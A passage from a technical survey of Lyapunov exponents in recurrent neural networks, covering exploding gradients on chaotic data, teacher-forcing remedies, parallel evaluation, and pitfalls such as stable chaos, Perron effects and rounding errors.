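Their first theorem is that if a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the product of Jacobians shrinks exponentially and the gradient stays bounded. To prove it, they multiply the Jacobians once around the cycle. Because the cycle is stable, all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix have absolute value below 1, so its powers shrink geometrically. The gradient is then a sum of terms that get smaller the further back in time they reach. For example, if each step back multiplies a term by 0.9 and no immediate effect is larger than 1, the sum can't exceed 10,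 however long the sequence is.

For most designs, the published proof covers the gradient only on the cycle itself. If the network is smooth, the proof extends easily to orbits that approach the cycle, because the Jacobians along such an orbit approach those of the cycle. The paper extends it for PLRNNs too, though the argument only holds if the cycle has no points on the borders between linear pieces. Stability also makes it hard for the network to learn long-range connections. If an effect shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps.

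The second theorem is that if a network has a chaotic attractor, the product of Jacobians and the gradient both diverge for almost every starting state in the basin. The divergence of the product follows directly from the definition of λ. The proof for the gradient uses an entry of the product that goes to infinity and a weight that feeds into it. One term of the sum for that weight's gradient then goes to infinity too.

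The last step of the proof doesn't rule out other terms cancelling the diverging one, and its conclusion can't hold for every weight. If a network consists of two unconnected halves, one chaotic and the other stable, the gradients for the stable half's weights are bounded. The gradient is also zero whenever the output matches the data exactly, since there is no error to pass back. But these are special cases, and one should expect exploding gradients in an ordinary chaotic network.

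The third theorem covers quasi-periodic attractors, where λ is zero. For any small ε, the norm of the product eventually stays between (1 − ε)^{T−1} and (1 + ε)^{T−1}. If the norm kept exceeding the upper bound, we could take logarithms and divide by T to get λ ≥ ln(1 + ε), which contradicts λ = 0. A similar argument gives the lower bound.

Gradients can still grow without limit in this case, only more slowly. For example, a network might rotate a point on the unit circle by a trainable angle at every step. Nearby points stay the same distance apart, but a small change in the angle shifts the point 1,000 times as far after 1,000 steps as after one. In a chaotic network with λ = 0.1, the corresponding factor after 1,000 steps would be about 10^43.

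All three theorems describe a network that already has the given type of attractor. An untrained network may well be stable, with bounded gradients. Its gradients start to explode as training begins to succeed, because a network that reproduces chaotic data must have a positive λ. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore argue that no architecture can solve the problem and that the training procedure has to change.

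### Why clipping the gradient is not enough

The common remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever it gets too long. Clipping keeps the weights from jumping but doesn't correct the direction of the update, which is also wrong.

Suppose λ is 0.015 per step and the sequence has 1,000 steps. An effect from the start of the sequence counts about three million times as much as one from the end. Clipping divides both by the same number, so the update has a reasonable length but still depends almost entirely on the oldest effects, which are the least useful for finding better weights. The network loses what it could have learned from the last few dozen steps.

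### Resetting the state at the right intervals

Mikhaeil and colleagues instead adapt teacher forcing, an old technique that replaces the network's state with one taken from the data. Doing this at every step would prevent the network from learning anything that takes longer than one step to show up. They do it only occasionally:

1. Estimate λ from the data, once, before training starts. Free software does this by measuring how fast similar stretches of the data diverge.
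2. Set the interval between resets to about one doubling time, τ = ln 2 / λ steps.
3. Run the network and, at each step, compare its output Bz_t with the observation x_t, where B is the output matrix.
4. Every τ steps, after recording the error, infer a state from the observation by inverting the output layer, and put it in place of the network's own state.
5. Continue from the new state. It doesn't depend on the old one, so the Jacobian across the reset is zero and no gradient passes through.
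6. Once training is over, run the network without any resets.

The inferred state in step 4 is (BᵀB)^{−1}Bᵀx_t in the original paper. BᵀB has no inverse if the network has more units than the data have variables, so later work uses the pseudoinverse of B, which gives the smallest state that produces the observed output. Each reset then erases whatever the network was storing in directions that don't affect its output.

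The reset interval τ has to be short enough that gradients don't explode, but long enough for training to capture the slower parts of the motion.

For the Lorenz system, Mikhaeil and colleagues used parameters that give a λ of 1.5 per unit of time, higher than the standard version's 0.905. With steps of 0.01 time units, λ is 0.015 per step and τ is 46.2 steps. They report that an LSTM did best with an interval of 30, over which a small gap grows by a factor of about 1.6. An interval of 5 was too short, and one of 200, over which the gap grows by a factor of 20, was too long.

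The formula therefore gives only the right order of magnitude for the best interval. For the Rössler system, another standard chaotic test case, it gives 77 steps, but the LSTM run that they label optimal again used 30. They suggest varying the interval a little around the estimate when its value is uncertain.

### What the comparisons show

Mikhaeil and colleagues judged each network by letting it run by itself and comparing its long-run behaviour with that of the data. They measured how much the two differed in their distributions of states and in their power spectra, which show how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. They gave little weight to forecast errors, because even a perfect model of a chaotic system soon departs from the data if its starting state is slightly off.

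On the Lorenz system and the Duffing oscillator, clipping did much worse than occasional resets for every design tested, including the LSTM, whose gates were meant to prevent such problems. The main comparison scaled every gradient to length 1, and other runs used different thresholds and another measure of gradient length.

A second comparison separates the two effects of a reset, cutting the gradient and correcting the state. The Lorenz data were cut into windows of 30 steps, the best interval for the LSTM, but each window started either from a zero state or from the state the network had reached. Both versions performed poorly, and the window length hardly mattered. Cutting the gradient is therefore not enough. If the state isn't corrected, the network's orbit soon becomes unrelated to the stretch of data it is supposed to match, and the error no longer provides useful information about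 the weights.

The method also worked on real temperature data from a weather station in Jena, Germany, from 2009 to 2016. Mikhaeil and colleagues removed trends and yearly cycles, reduced the noise, smoothed the series and kept every fifth value. They estimated a λ of 0.016 per step, which gives an interval of about 43 steps, and the best interval was close to this for all three designs. Clipping again performed worse. Because the data were so heavily processed, the exponent describes the series the networks had to learn better than it describes the weather.

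### A gentler correction at every step

Occasional resets have two weaknesses. One needs an estimate of λ before training, and the gradient can still grow between resets if the network happens to expand faster than the data. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, avoid both by correcting the state slightly at every step. They replace the state z_t with

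(1 − α)z_t + αz̄_t,

where z̄_t is the state inferred from the data and α is between 0 and 1. The next state follows from this mixture. By the chain rule, every step Jacobian now carries an extra factor of 1 − α, so a product over k steps carries (1 − α)^k.

The correction adds ln(1 − α), a negative number, to the growth rate of the gradient. For the Lorenz data above, an α of about 0.015 would cancel the average growth. Because the correction is present only during training, the network's own exponent doesn't have to fall, so the network can learn to be chaotic without exploding gradients.

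A larger α guarantees that the gradient stays bounded, which averages don't. If no step Jacobian has a norm above σ, where σ is at least 1, then α = 1 − 1/σ keeps the norm of every product of Jacobians at or below 1. For σ = 1.25, α is 0.2. Hess and colleagues found such values too high in practice, because effects from the past then fade too quickly. Their adaptive version starts training with α = 1, which lets no gradient through, and gradually lowers it to a limit that is repeatedly re-estimated from the Jacobians. This limit is meant to keep gradients from growing or shrinking much across a training sequence.

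They tested the method on recordings of a human heartbeat (ECG) and of brain activity from 64 electrodes (EEG). The network was a "shallow" PLRNN, which passes its state through one hidden layer of ReLUs. The table gives medians over 20 training runs, and lower is better in every column. "Mismatch" is the difference between the distributions of states.

| Method | ECG mismatch | EEG mismatch | EEG forecast error at 20 steps |
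|---|---|---|---|
| Correction at every step, α chosen by search | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Correction at every step, adaptive α | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.54 |
| Same network, occasional resets | 7.1 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Reservoir computer | 5.3 | 14 | 0.59 |
| LSTM, shortened backpropagation | 15.2 | 30 | 0.92 |

The comparison with occasional resets is not quite even, because Hess and colleagues took the interval between resets from the formula instead of tuning it. But the adaptive version had no tuned α either, and it did almost as well as the version with a tuned α. On simulated systems such as Lorenz, nearly all recent methods do well and differ little. Hess and colleagues also saw less benefit when they used tanh or another kind of PLRNN, so part of the success may come from the design of the network.

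The method has since become a standard baseline. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) uses it to represent the state of the art among deterministic models, with α from 0 to 0.5.

With forcing, the loss measures errors in a run that the data keep correcting, but the finished network has to run alone. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, examine one consequence for networks that switch between linear rules depending on which units are active. With noisy data, it can be unclear which rule applied at a given moment, but the forced loss assumes a single sequence of rules. By an overall measure of curvature, it was about 10 to 1,000 times as sharply curved as a loss that allows for the uncertainty, though this was not true in most individual directions. Someone who used the forced loss to judge how precisely the data determine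 the weights could therefore be far too confident.

### Chaos also prevents parallel computation

Training is also slow because a recurrent network normally has to compute its states one after another. Newer methods guess all T states, s_1, …, s_T, at once and then improve the guess. They take the difference between each state and the one the update rule F gives from the state before it, s_t − F(s_{t−1}), and minimise half the sum of the squared differences. This sum is zero only for the true orbit. Each round solves a linear recurrence, which a graphics processor can do in time proportional to log T, so the method is faster than computing the states in order if it needs few rounds.

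Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that the number of rounds depends on λ. Their main theorem concerns a number μ that measures how steep the function being minimised is. The squared length of its gradient is always at least 2μ times its height above the minimum, so a tiny μ means that an optimiser can get stuck on nearly flat ground far from the answer. They assume that the norm of any k successive Jacobians lies between b e^{λk} and a e^{λk}, where a is at least 1 and b at most 1. Then

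(1/a) (e^λ − 1)/(e^{λT} − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(e^{−λ(T−1)}/b, 1).

For a = b = 1 and T = 1,000, √μ is at least 0.095 when λ is −0.1 and below 10^−43 when λ is 0.1. Making the sequence longer doesn't lower the first bound.

Suppose a candidate sequence starts with an error of one millionth in its first state and follows the update rule exactly from then on. Its only mismatch with the rule or the starting state is that one millionth, so it looks almost perfect. In a stable network it is almost right, because the error fades, but in a chaotic network the error grows until the later states are unrelated to the true orbit.

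For stable systems, Gonzalez and colleagues derive a total computing time proportional to (log T)², provided errors don't grow too much before they start to shrink. In random tanh networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of rounds rose sharply just where λ crossed zero. On a modern graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as the ordinary one for stable networks, but took about ten times as long for chaotic ones. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that other optimisers also need more steps as λ rises.

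The sign of λ alone doesn't quite decide the matter, because the assumption about the Jacobians has to hold for every candidate sequence, including those nowhere near an orbit. The one-unit network z_t = tanh(2z_{t−1} + s_t) from the previous section has a λ below −1.3 when its inputs are small. But a candidate sequence that stays near zero has Jacobians close to 2, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gonzalez and colleagues show that such cases can still work. In a system with two stable valleys separated by an unstable ridge, where λ was −0.0145, the number of rounds grew more slowly than the sequence length.

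The size of a positive λ is a poor predictor of how slow the method will be. The next table shows some of their results for chaotic systems run for 30,000 steps. Each round fixes at least one more state, so the method needs at most 30,000 rounds. An observer is a copy of the system that measurements continually steer towards the original.

| System | λ | Rounds | λ of observer | Rounds for observer |
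|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| ABC flow | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

The ABC flow has a much larger λ than the Rössler system but needed only about a seventh as many rounds. Every observer needed very few rounds. Teacher forcing creates something similar to an observer, a system that would be chaotic by itself but follows the data. A network under teacher forcing should therefore be easy to evaluate in parallel, even if it is chaotic when it runs alone.

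These results give designers a reason to keep λ negative throughout training. Gonzalez and colleagues describe two recent designs that do this, one through how it represents its weights and the other by limiting the norms of its weight matrices. The second was scaled to seven billion parameters and performed very well as a language model. As with the earlier stable designs, the guarantee of a negative λ may not hold in closed loop.

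### Do trained networks have the right exponents?

A network that has learned a chaotic system should have the same λ as the system. To check this, one runs the trained network by itself and applies the QR method to its Jacobians.

A trained network usually has more exponents than its source. An LSTM with 200 units has 400, while a source with 128 variables has 128. The additional exponents reflect the network's design rather than the data. They do no harm if strongly negative, because perturbations in those directions die out quickly and λ is unaffected.

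The usual test case is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe the irregular flickering of a flame front. Vlachas and colleagues trained a GRU with 2,000 units and a reservoir computer with 9,000 on simulations of the equation with 128 grid points. Özalp and colleagues gave two LSTMs the values at only 32 of 128 grid points and trained them to predict the values at all 128. They trained one with complete target data and the other without the missing values but with a loss that penalised predictions that broke the equation.

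| Network | Input | λ of source | Error in the network's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | All 128 points | 0.088 | 4% |
| Reservoir computer | All 128 points | 0.088 | 5.3% |
| LSTM trained on complete targets | 32 points | 0.08 | 3.7% |
| LSTM trained with the equation | 32 points | 0.08 | 0.2% |

All four networks are clearly chaotic, and their exponents are close to the right value. The GRU and the reservoir computer also gave the correct attractor dimension of about 15. The LSTMs matched about the first 29 exponents well.

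All of them miss two exponents that should be zero. When Vlachas and colleagues inserted the two zeros by hand, the rest of the spectrum matched the true one, with a mean absolute error of 0.008 for the GRU and 0.012 for the reservoir computer. They don't identify the cause. One possibility is that the equation preserves the average height of the front, so raising the whole front slightly creates a difference that doesn't decay. This would account for a zero exponent. But if every training example has the same average height, the data contain no information about such a change.

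A network can fail on harder systems. Özalp and colleagues used a version of the Lorenz-96 atmosphere model with 20 variables, six positive Lyapunov exponents and an attractor dimension of 13.4. They hid some of the variables and counted the positive exponents of the LSTM they had trained with the equations.

| Hidden variables | Observed variables | Positive exponents in the network |
|---|---|---|
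| 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 |

They suggest, as a rule of thumb, observing at least as many variables as the attractor has dimensions. The middle row meets this condition, but a positive exponent is still missing, so the rule seems slightly optimistic. The LSTM without the equations did much worse: its exponents were far off in all three cases, and when it ran by itself, the hidden variables settled into what looked like a fixed point or a regular oscillation. With all 20 variables available, both LSTMs had reproduced the exponents well.

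In the most detailed check so far, Sisodia and Jalan (2026), in *Finite-time Lyaponov analysis of a trained reservoir computer*, trained a reservoir computer with 400 units on a much simpler source, the logistic map x_t = μx_{t−1}(1 − x_{t−1}). The training data came from only four values of μ, between 3.92 and 3.95, and the network received μ as an extra input. They then ran the network in closed loop at other values of μ. Over a wide range, the network's λ followed the map's, including most of the dips where chaos gives way to a stable cycle.

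The transitions occur at nearly the same values of μ in the network as in the map. The chaotic attractor suddenly grows at μ ≈ 3.857 in the map and μ ≈ 3.856 in the network. A stable cycle of three states replaces chaos at μ ≈ 3.828 in the map and μ ≈ 3.826 in the network.

Sisodia and Jalan also compared the map's and the network's exponents over short segments of an orbit. These exponents vary from one segment to the next. At μ = 3.7, over 500 steps, both distributions were bell-shaped. Near μ = 4, over 15 steps, both had a sharp peak at the long-run value, which is ln 2 for the map. But the map's distribution had two spikes over two steps and four over three steps, while the network's had a different number. So the network stretches small gaps at the right rate on average but doesn't reproduce how the stretching varies from step to step.

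### Why a good short forecast can come with the wrong λ

A model with a small forecast error can still have the wrong λ, because λ depends on derivatives, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. Suppose a model of the logistic map at μ = 4 first rounds x to the nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced numbers and then applies the correct rule. Its error after one step is at most about 0.002, and its forecasts stay useful for about eight steps. But its graph is a staircase with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its λ is minus infinity. The model has at most 1,000 possible outputs, so every orbit ends in a cycle. A network with steep sigmoid units could closely approximate this staircase.

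The training data also contain little information about states away from the attractor. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, and a network with hundreds of units can be pushed off it in hundreds of directions. If small pushes grow in one of these directions, the network may still predict every training example well but drift away from the attractor when it runs on its own output. Its λ would then reflect the network's errors instead of the Lorenz system's dynamics.

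Training a network on free-running forecasts that extend far beyond the predictable range rewards it for settling down, which lowers λ. Once a forecast no longer tracks the chaotic system, its squared error averages about twice the variance of the data, while a forecast that stays at the mean has about half that error.

In the EEG results above, the network trained with occasional resets had less than half the forecast error of the one trained with continuous correction, but its long-run distribution of states was much further from that of the data.

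Herz and colleagues measured the effect on λ. They started with 12 networks that had learned the Lorenz system through teacher forcing and had a λ close to the correct value. They then added random noise to the networks' rules and trained them further to maximize the probability of short windows of data. This raised the probability of data the networks had not seen, but when the training could change the networks' weights as well as the noise levels, λ fell far below the correct value.

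One explanation is that a noisy model can account for irregular data either by being chaotic or by being stable but continually perturbed by noise. The stable version may fit better over short windows. Herz and colleagues computed λ with the noise switched off, which leaves only the stable dynamics.

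## When does the exponent give the wrong answer?

The sign of λ can be misleading, because a regular orbit can have a positive exponent and a highly irregular one can have a negative exponent. A computed exponent can also differ from the true one, because every run is finite and computers round numbers.

### Positive exponents without chaos

Mikhaeil and colleagues describe a positive λ as necessary but not sufficient for chaos. The easiest way to get a false positive is to start a network from the zero state, as most software does by default. If a tanh network, LSTM or GRU has no biases and no input, zero is a fixed point, so the network stays there. For the one-unit network z_t = tanh(2z_{t−1}), starting from zero gives λ = ln 2, although every other starting state leads to a stable fixed point near 0.96 or −0.96.

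Other unstable fixed points, such as the one in the two-unit unitary network, cause the same error, and so do unstable cycles. In the tent-map network, the cycle between 0.4 and 0.8 has the same exponent as the chaotic orbits.

One check for these cases is to compare each state with earlier ones. A chaotic orbit often passes close to an earlier state but then moves away from its old path, while a cycle keeps retracing the same path. A second check is to add a small random number to every component of the starting state and repeat the run. If the exponent changes sign, the first orbit was exceptional.

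An orbit that grows without limit can look bounded for a while. The rule z_t = ReLU(1.1z_{t−1}) has a positive λ of about 0.095, but starting from 0.001, z takes 73 steps to pass 1. A run ten times as long would show the growth, though a proof that the states stay bounded is better. With zero input, tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs don't need this check.

### Threshold units and jumps

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. Every step Jacobian of a network of such units is therefore zero, and λ is minus infinity whatever the network does.

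Such a network can generate pseudo-random numbers. In one example with 32 threshold units, units 2 to 31 each copy the previous value of the unit before them, and unit 1 switches on if exactly one of units 28 and 31 was on. A single threshold unit can't compute "exactly one" from those two inputs alone, so unit 32 switches on if units 27 and 30 were both on, which means that units 28 and 31 are both on now. Unit 1 then subtracts twice the value of unit 32 from the sum of units 28 and 31. This is a standard shift register, and from almost any starting state it repeats only after 2,147,483,647 steps.

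If we change every unit by less than 1/8, the difference disappears after one step. But if we flip unit 1, the changed and unchanged networks go on to disagree, on average, in about half of the first 31 units. Steep sigmoid units behave in nearly the same way, and λ is below −19 when we multiply their inputs by 50. The test correctly excludes chaos because the network has a stable cycle, but a million steps would not be enough to observe it.

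Jumps can also come from how people use a network. For example, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou fed the most likely word back as the next input. A suitable check is to force the second most likely word once and see whether the new text eventually matches the original again, allowing for a shift in time.

### Stable chaos

In large systems with jumps, irregular motion can last extremely long even though λ is negative. Physicists call this stable chaos. The main example that Politi and Torcini (2009), in *Stable chaos*, review is a chain of sites, each holding a number x between 0 and 1. Every step has two parts:

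1. If x is below 1/2.7 (about 0.370), multiply it by 2.7. Otherwise, replace it with 0.07 + 0.1(x − 1/2.7).
2. Replace each site's new value with the average of that value and those of its two neighbours.

The first part sends 0.3703 to 0.9998 but 0.3704 to 0.0700. A gap of 0.0001 grows to 0.93 in one step, even though the slope is always either 2.7 or 0.1.

A site without neighbours soon settles into a cycle of three states. The slopes along it are 2.7, 2.7 and 0.1. Their product is 0.729, so λ is about −0.105. *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems* explains that stable chaos needs coupling, because in a single map every perturbation eventually dies out. In a chain, perturbations can spread from site to site. The irregular motion still ends in a cycle, but the average time to reach it can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. With 100 sites, reaching the cycle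 already takes too long in practice.

Zou, Guan and Lai (*Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems*, 2009) found that in this kind of motion the orbit repeatedly approaches a boundary between basins of attraction and then jumps to a distant part of the state space.

Politi and Torcini replaced the jump with a slope and still found stable chaos, with λ negative, as long as the slope was steep enough. With a somewhat gentler slope, λ was positive, but large perturbations still spread along the chain faster than tiny ones. The two spread at the same speed, as in ordinary chaos, only when the slope was gentler still.

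The best neural examples are networks of spiking neurons, which affect one another through brief pulses. *Stable Irregular Dynamics in Complex Neural Networks* (2007) shows analytically that almost every orbit in one class of these networks is stable, even when the neurons fire very irregularly. *Stable chaos in fluctuation driven neural circuits* (2014) simulated up to 10,000 neurons and extrapolated to infinite size. The exponent was 0.335 for wide pulses and −0.034 for narrow ones. The negative value suggests that stable chaos doesn't disappear in large networks.

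*Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) describes each orbit in such a network as surrounded by a "flux tube". Perturbations smaller than the tube's radius die out, while larger ones make the states separate exponentially. The radius is proportional to 1/√(KN), where N is the number of neurons and K the number of connections per neuron. With K fixed, quadrupling N halves the radius, so in a very large network almost any realistic disturbance pushes the state out of the tube.

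*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) measures the tubes' radius by perturbing the state by different amounts and recording how often the perturbed and original states separate. The tubes narrow as spike onset becomes less abrupt, and they vanish at a critical value.

The same check works for any recurrent network. You can vary the gap from about 10^−8 up to the width of the attractor and plot the share of copies that separate. If small gaps close but larger ones grow, λ describes only part of the behaviour. The growth of larger gaps alone doesn't prove the motion is irregular, because a large push may move the copy to another attractor. In the one-unit network above, a push from 0.96 to −0.96 creates a permanent gap between two fixed points.

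### Runs that are too short

Some networks are chaotic for a long time and then stop. Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott (2014), in *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units*, added a connection of strength s from each unit to itself in the standard random tanh network:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + s tanh(x_i) + g Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j).

When s is above 1, a unit on its own can rest at either of two values. At g = 3 and s above about 1.13, the whole network has stable fixed points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of units. The network's activity is chaotic at first but eventually settles at one of these points. The settling time also grows exponentially with the number of units, so it is too long to observe in a large network. The exponent computed during this chaotic transient is positive, but the infinite-time exponent λ is not.

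Researchers can detect transient chaos by starting many runs and counting how many are still irregular at different times. If 1% of the remaining irregular runs settle every 1,000 steps, a single run has a 90% chance of still looking chaotic after 10,000 steps, but about ten out of 100 runs would have settled by then. Smaller networks of the same kind are also worth testing, because their transients are shorter.

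The opposite error is possible too. *Stability in Chaos* (2017) reports that orbits of a typical chaotic system can remain stable for surprisingly long times. The reservoir computer that Sisodia and Jalan trained on the logistic map behaves similarly near the point where a three-state cycle replaces chaos. Its output stays almost periodic for long stretches between chaotic bursts. A short run may contain only one kind of behaviour, so it is better to compare exponents from many separate stretches.

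Distinguishing an exponent near zero from zero itself takes an especially long run. If the logarithm of the stretching factor varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average after T steps is 1/√T. A λ of 0.001 is then two standard errors from zero only after four million steps. Researchers usually don't justify the length of their runs, even though running estimates can jump unexpectedly (Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov, 2014, *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations*).

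Quasi-periodic motion can look like weak chaos for the same reason. If a gap grows in proportion to time, its estimated exponent after T steps is ln T / T, which is positive for every finite run.

| Steps | Estimate for linear growth | Estimate for exponential growth with λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |

At 1,000 steps the regular motion still has the larger estimate, but unlike the estimate for the chaotic motion, it keeps falling towards zero. A frequency spectrum is a useful second check because quasi-periodic motion has sharp lines at combinations of a few basic frequencies, while chaos usually has a continuous background.

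### Several attractors

A run from one starting state tests only one attractor. Pazó's random network at g = 0.92, for instance, is chaotic from some starting states and settles to zero activity from others, so the answer from a single run can depend on where it starts.

The remedy is to use many starting states, but rare basins are easy to miss. If 5% of starting states lead to chaos, 20 random starts will miss it 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 59. If every starting state is small, even thousands of runs may miss an attractor that only large states reach.

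### Perron effects

Even with exact arithmetic and infinitely long runs, the sign of λ can wrongly indicate whether a particular orbit is stable. Oskar Perron gave the first example in 1930, and mathematicians call such cases Perron effects.

Balibrea and Caballero (2014), in *Examples on Perron effects in autonomous discrete systems*, construct a continuous rule on the interval from 0 to 1 that sends 0 to 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 7/8 and so on. Its slope at each of these points is exactly 2, so the orbit has λ = ln 2, yet the orbit is stable. The rule never reverses the order of two states, so an orbit that starts just above 0 stays between this one and 1. After n steps, this orbit is 1/2^n away from 1, so the gap between the two orbits is at most 1/2^n.

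The slope is misleading because it is close to 2 only in a narrow window around each point, and the windows become ten times narrower at every step. A gap that starts at one millionth and doubles each time leaves the window after about four steps. Outside the window, the slope at the orbit no longer describes how the gap changes.

They also construct an orbit that is unstable even though the slope is 1/2 at every step, which gives λ = −ln 2. Gaps halve at each step, but the windows shrink to a quarter of their width, so any gap eventually becomes too wide for its window. Just outside the window, the rule drops to zero, so some orbits that start as close as we like to the original fall below 1/2 when the original is already above 7/8.

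Neither rule has a continuous derivative at 1, the point both orbits approach. Balibrea and Caballero show that neither failure can occur for a rule on an interval if the derivative is continuous on the whole interval, including its ends, and the average logarithm of the slope converges equally fast from every point along the orbit.

*Lyapunov exponents, sensitivity, and stability for non-autonomous discrete systems* (Shao, Shi and Zhu, 2016) extends such results to one-dimensional rules that change at every step, as they do when inputs drive a network. If the second derivatives have a common bound and the limit defining λ exists, a finite negative exponent guarantees that nearby orbits converge exponentially. For a positive exponent to guarantee instability, the slopes along the orbit must also stay away from zero. A one-unit tanh network with a fixed nonzero weight and bounded inputs meets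 these conditions.

In higher dimensions, smoothness isn't enough. Leonov (2008), in *Strange Attractors and Classical Stability Theory*, gives Perron's original example in continuous time:

dx_1/dt = −a x_1

dx_2/dt = (sin ln(t+1) + cos ln(t+1) − 2a) x_2 + x_1²

For a tiny perturbation of the zero state, the term x_1² is negligible. When a = 0.505, the exponents without this term are −0.505 and −0.01, but with it almost every solution grows exponentially. The factor in brackets alternates between strong damping and strong growth, and each phase lasts many times longer than the one before, so x_2 goes through ever deeper dips and recoveries. During a dip, x_1² adds a little to x_2, and the whole recovery then amplifies that addition.

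According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, the sign of the largest exponent does determine stability if the linearised equations are regular, meaning that the exponents add up to the lowest rate at which volumes grow in the long run. The equations in Perron's example are not regular, because the exponents add up to −0.515 but the average growth rate of areas keeps returning to about −2.515.

The equations are always regular at a fixed point or a cycle. *Differences and similarities in the analysis of Lorenz, Chen, and Lu systems* (2014) notes that, by Oseledets' theorem, they are also regular for almost every starting state under an invariant measure. Perron effects are therefore unlikely in an ordinary zero-input run. They are a more realistic concern in a driven run whose input statistics keep drifting, because the theorem then doesn't apply.

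A practical check is to compute the exponent over successive stretches, each several times longer than the last. If the averages keep changing substantially, the sign of any one of them is unreliable. Even the logistic map has exceptional orbits like this. *Topological invariance of the sign of the Lyapunov exponents in one-dimensional maps* constructs a starting point whose running average keeps returning to both −0.07 and 0.69.

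### Computer arithmetic

A digital computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits, so a network on a computer has only finitely many states. With zero input, the network must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from then on, so strictly speaking its run is not chaotic.

In the tent-map network, this happens almost immediately. Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left, and the fold removes the part above 1. Each step therefore discards one digit without replacing it. A double-precision number has 53 significant digits, so a run typically reaches zero after roughly 50 steps. From x = 0.1, for example, the exact orbit goes to 0.2 and 0.4 and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4. The computed orbit reaches 1 at step 55 and stays at 0 from step 56.

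The collapse can't be predicted from the Jacobians, because every factor up to that point has size 2 and the estimate is exactly ln 2. After the collapse, the estimate depends on the derivative that the software assigns to a ReLU at zero. It stays at ln 2 if the derivative is 1, but with the usual choice of 0, the product of Jacobians becomes zero and the estimate drops to minus infinity. Looking at the states is enough to catch the problem.

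The tent map is an extreme case because its slopes are exact powers of two, so the computer never has to round. With most other weights, rounding keeps producing new final digits. If rounding acted like a random choice among M states, the network would first repeat a state after roughly √M steps. For an attractor of dimension D and numbers with b binary digits, this is about 2^{bD/2} steps. With D = 2, it is about 10^16 steps in double precision but only a few hundred in a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Low-precision networks can therefore repeat soon enough to matter in practice.

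When people call a simulated network chaotic, they mean the exact rule that the computer approximates. Rounding errors grow in a chaotic system, so the computed orbit soon leaves the exact orbit from the same starting state. But an exact orbit from a slightly different starting state may stay close to the computed one. This is called shadowing, and it is one justification for using a simulation to draw conclusions about the exact rule. Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that shadowing lasts for all time in uniformly hyperbolic systems, where every small gap between orbits splits into parts that steadily grow or shrink. Few networks are likely to meet that condition. Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi showed in 1987 that shadowing can still last for a very long but finite time in other systems.

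Shadowing guarantees an exact orbit near the computed one, but that orbit may not be typical. The tent-map run that collapses to zero has no rounding errors after the first state, so it is an exact orbit. It is very unusual, though, because almost every real starting number has a binary expansion that never becomes all zeros.

Repeating the run at higher precision also helps. If the chaos is real, λ and the statistics of the states should hardly change, while any collapse or repetition should come later. With 200 binary digits, the tent-map run lasts about 200 steps before collapsing instead of 50, which shows that the arithmetic causes the collapse.

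### What a proof adds

A proof can establish that the exact rule has chaotic orbits without relying on a long simulation. One method is to find a homoclinic orbit, which moves away from an unstable fixed point and later returns to it. The tent map has a fixed point at 2/3, where small gaps double at each step. The following orbit nevertheless ends exactly there:

31/48 → 17/24 → 7/12 → 5/6 → 1/3 → 2/3.

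We can extend this orbit backwards forever, with earlier states ever closer to 2/3. Frederick Marotto proved that if a smooth map has a fixed point that repels in every direction, and a non-degenerate orbit of this kind returns to that point, then the map has infinitely many cycles and uncountably many irregular orbits. Stephen Smale had proved a similar result for invertible maps, in which the homoclinic orbit creates a horseshoe.

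Such proofs exist for neural networks. In 1991 Xin Wang proved that a network of two sigmoid units can become chaotic through a series of period doublings. In 1997 Luonan Chen and Kazuyuki Aihara used Marotto's theorem to prove chaos in a class of discrete-time recurrent networks. For the earlier examples, a sigmoid network with constant input and a unitary network with positive biases, the proof is a horseshoe-like argument in which one step of the network stretches certain intervals across one another.

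When the stretching is too hard to check by hand, a computer can check it with interval arithmetic, as suggested earlier for the two-unit LSTM. If the stretched pieces overlap their targets by some margin, the proof also holds for every network with sufficiently similar weights. With hundreds of units, the ranges that replace exact numbers tend to widen at every step until they are too wide to prove anything.

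A horseshoe alone doesn't show what a typical run will do, as the sigmoid network with constant input illustrates. For most networks, the evidence for a chaotic attractor is still a computed λ that stays positive for many starting states, in longer runs and at higher precision.
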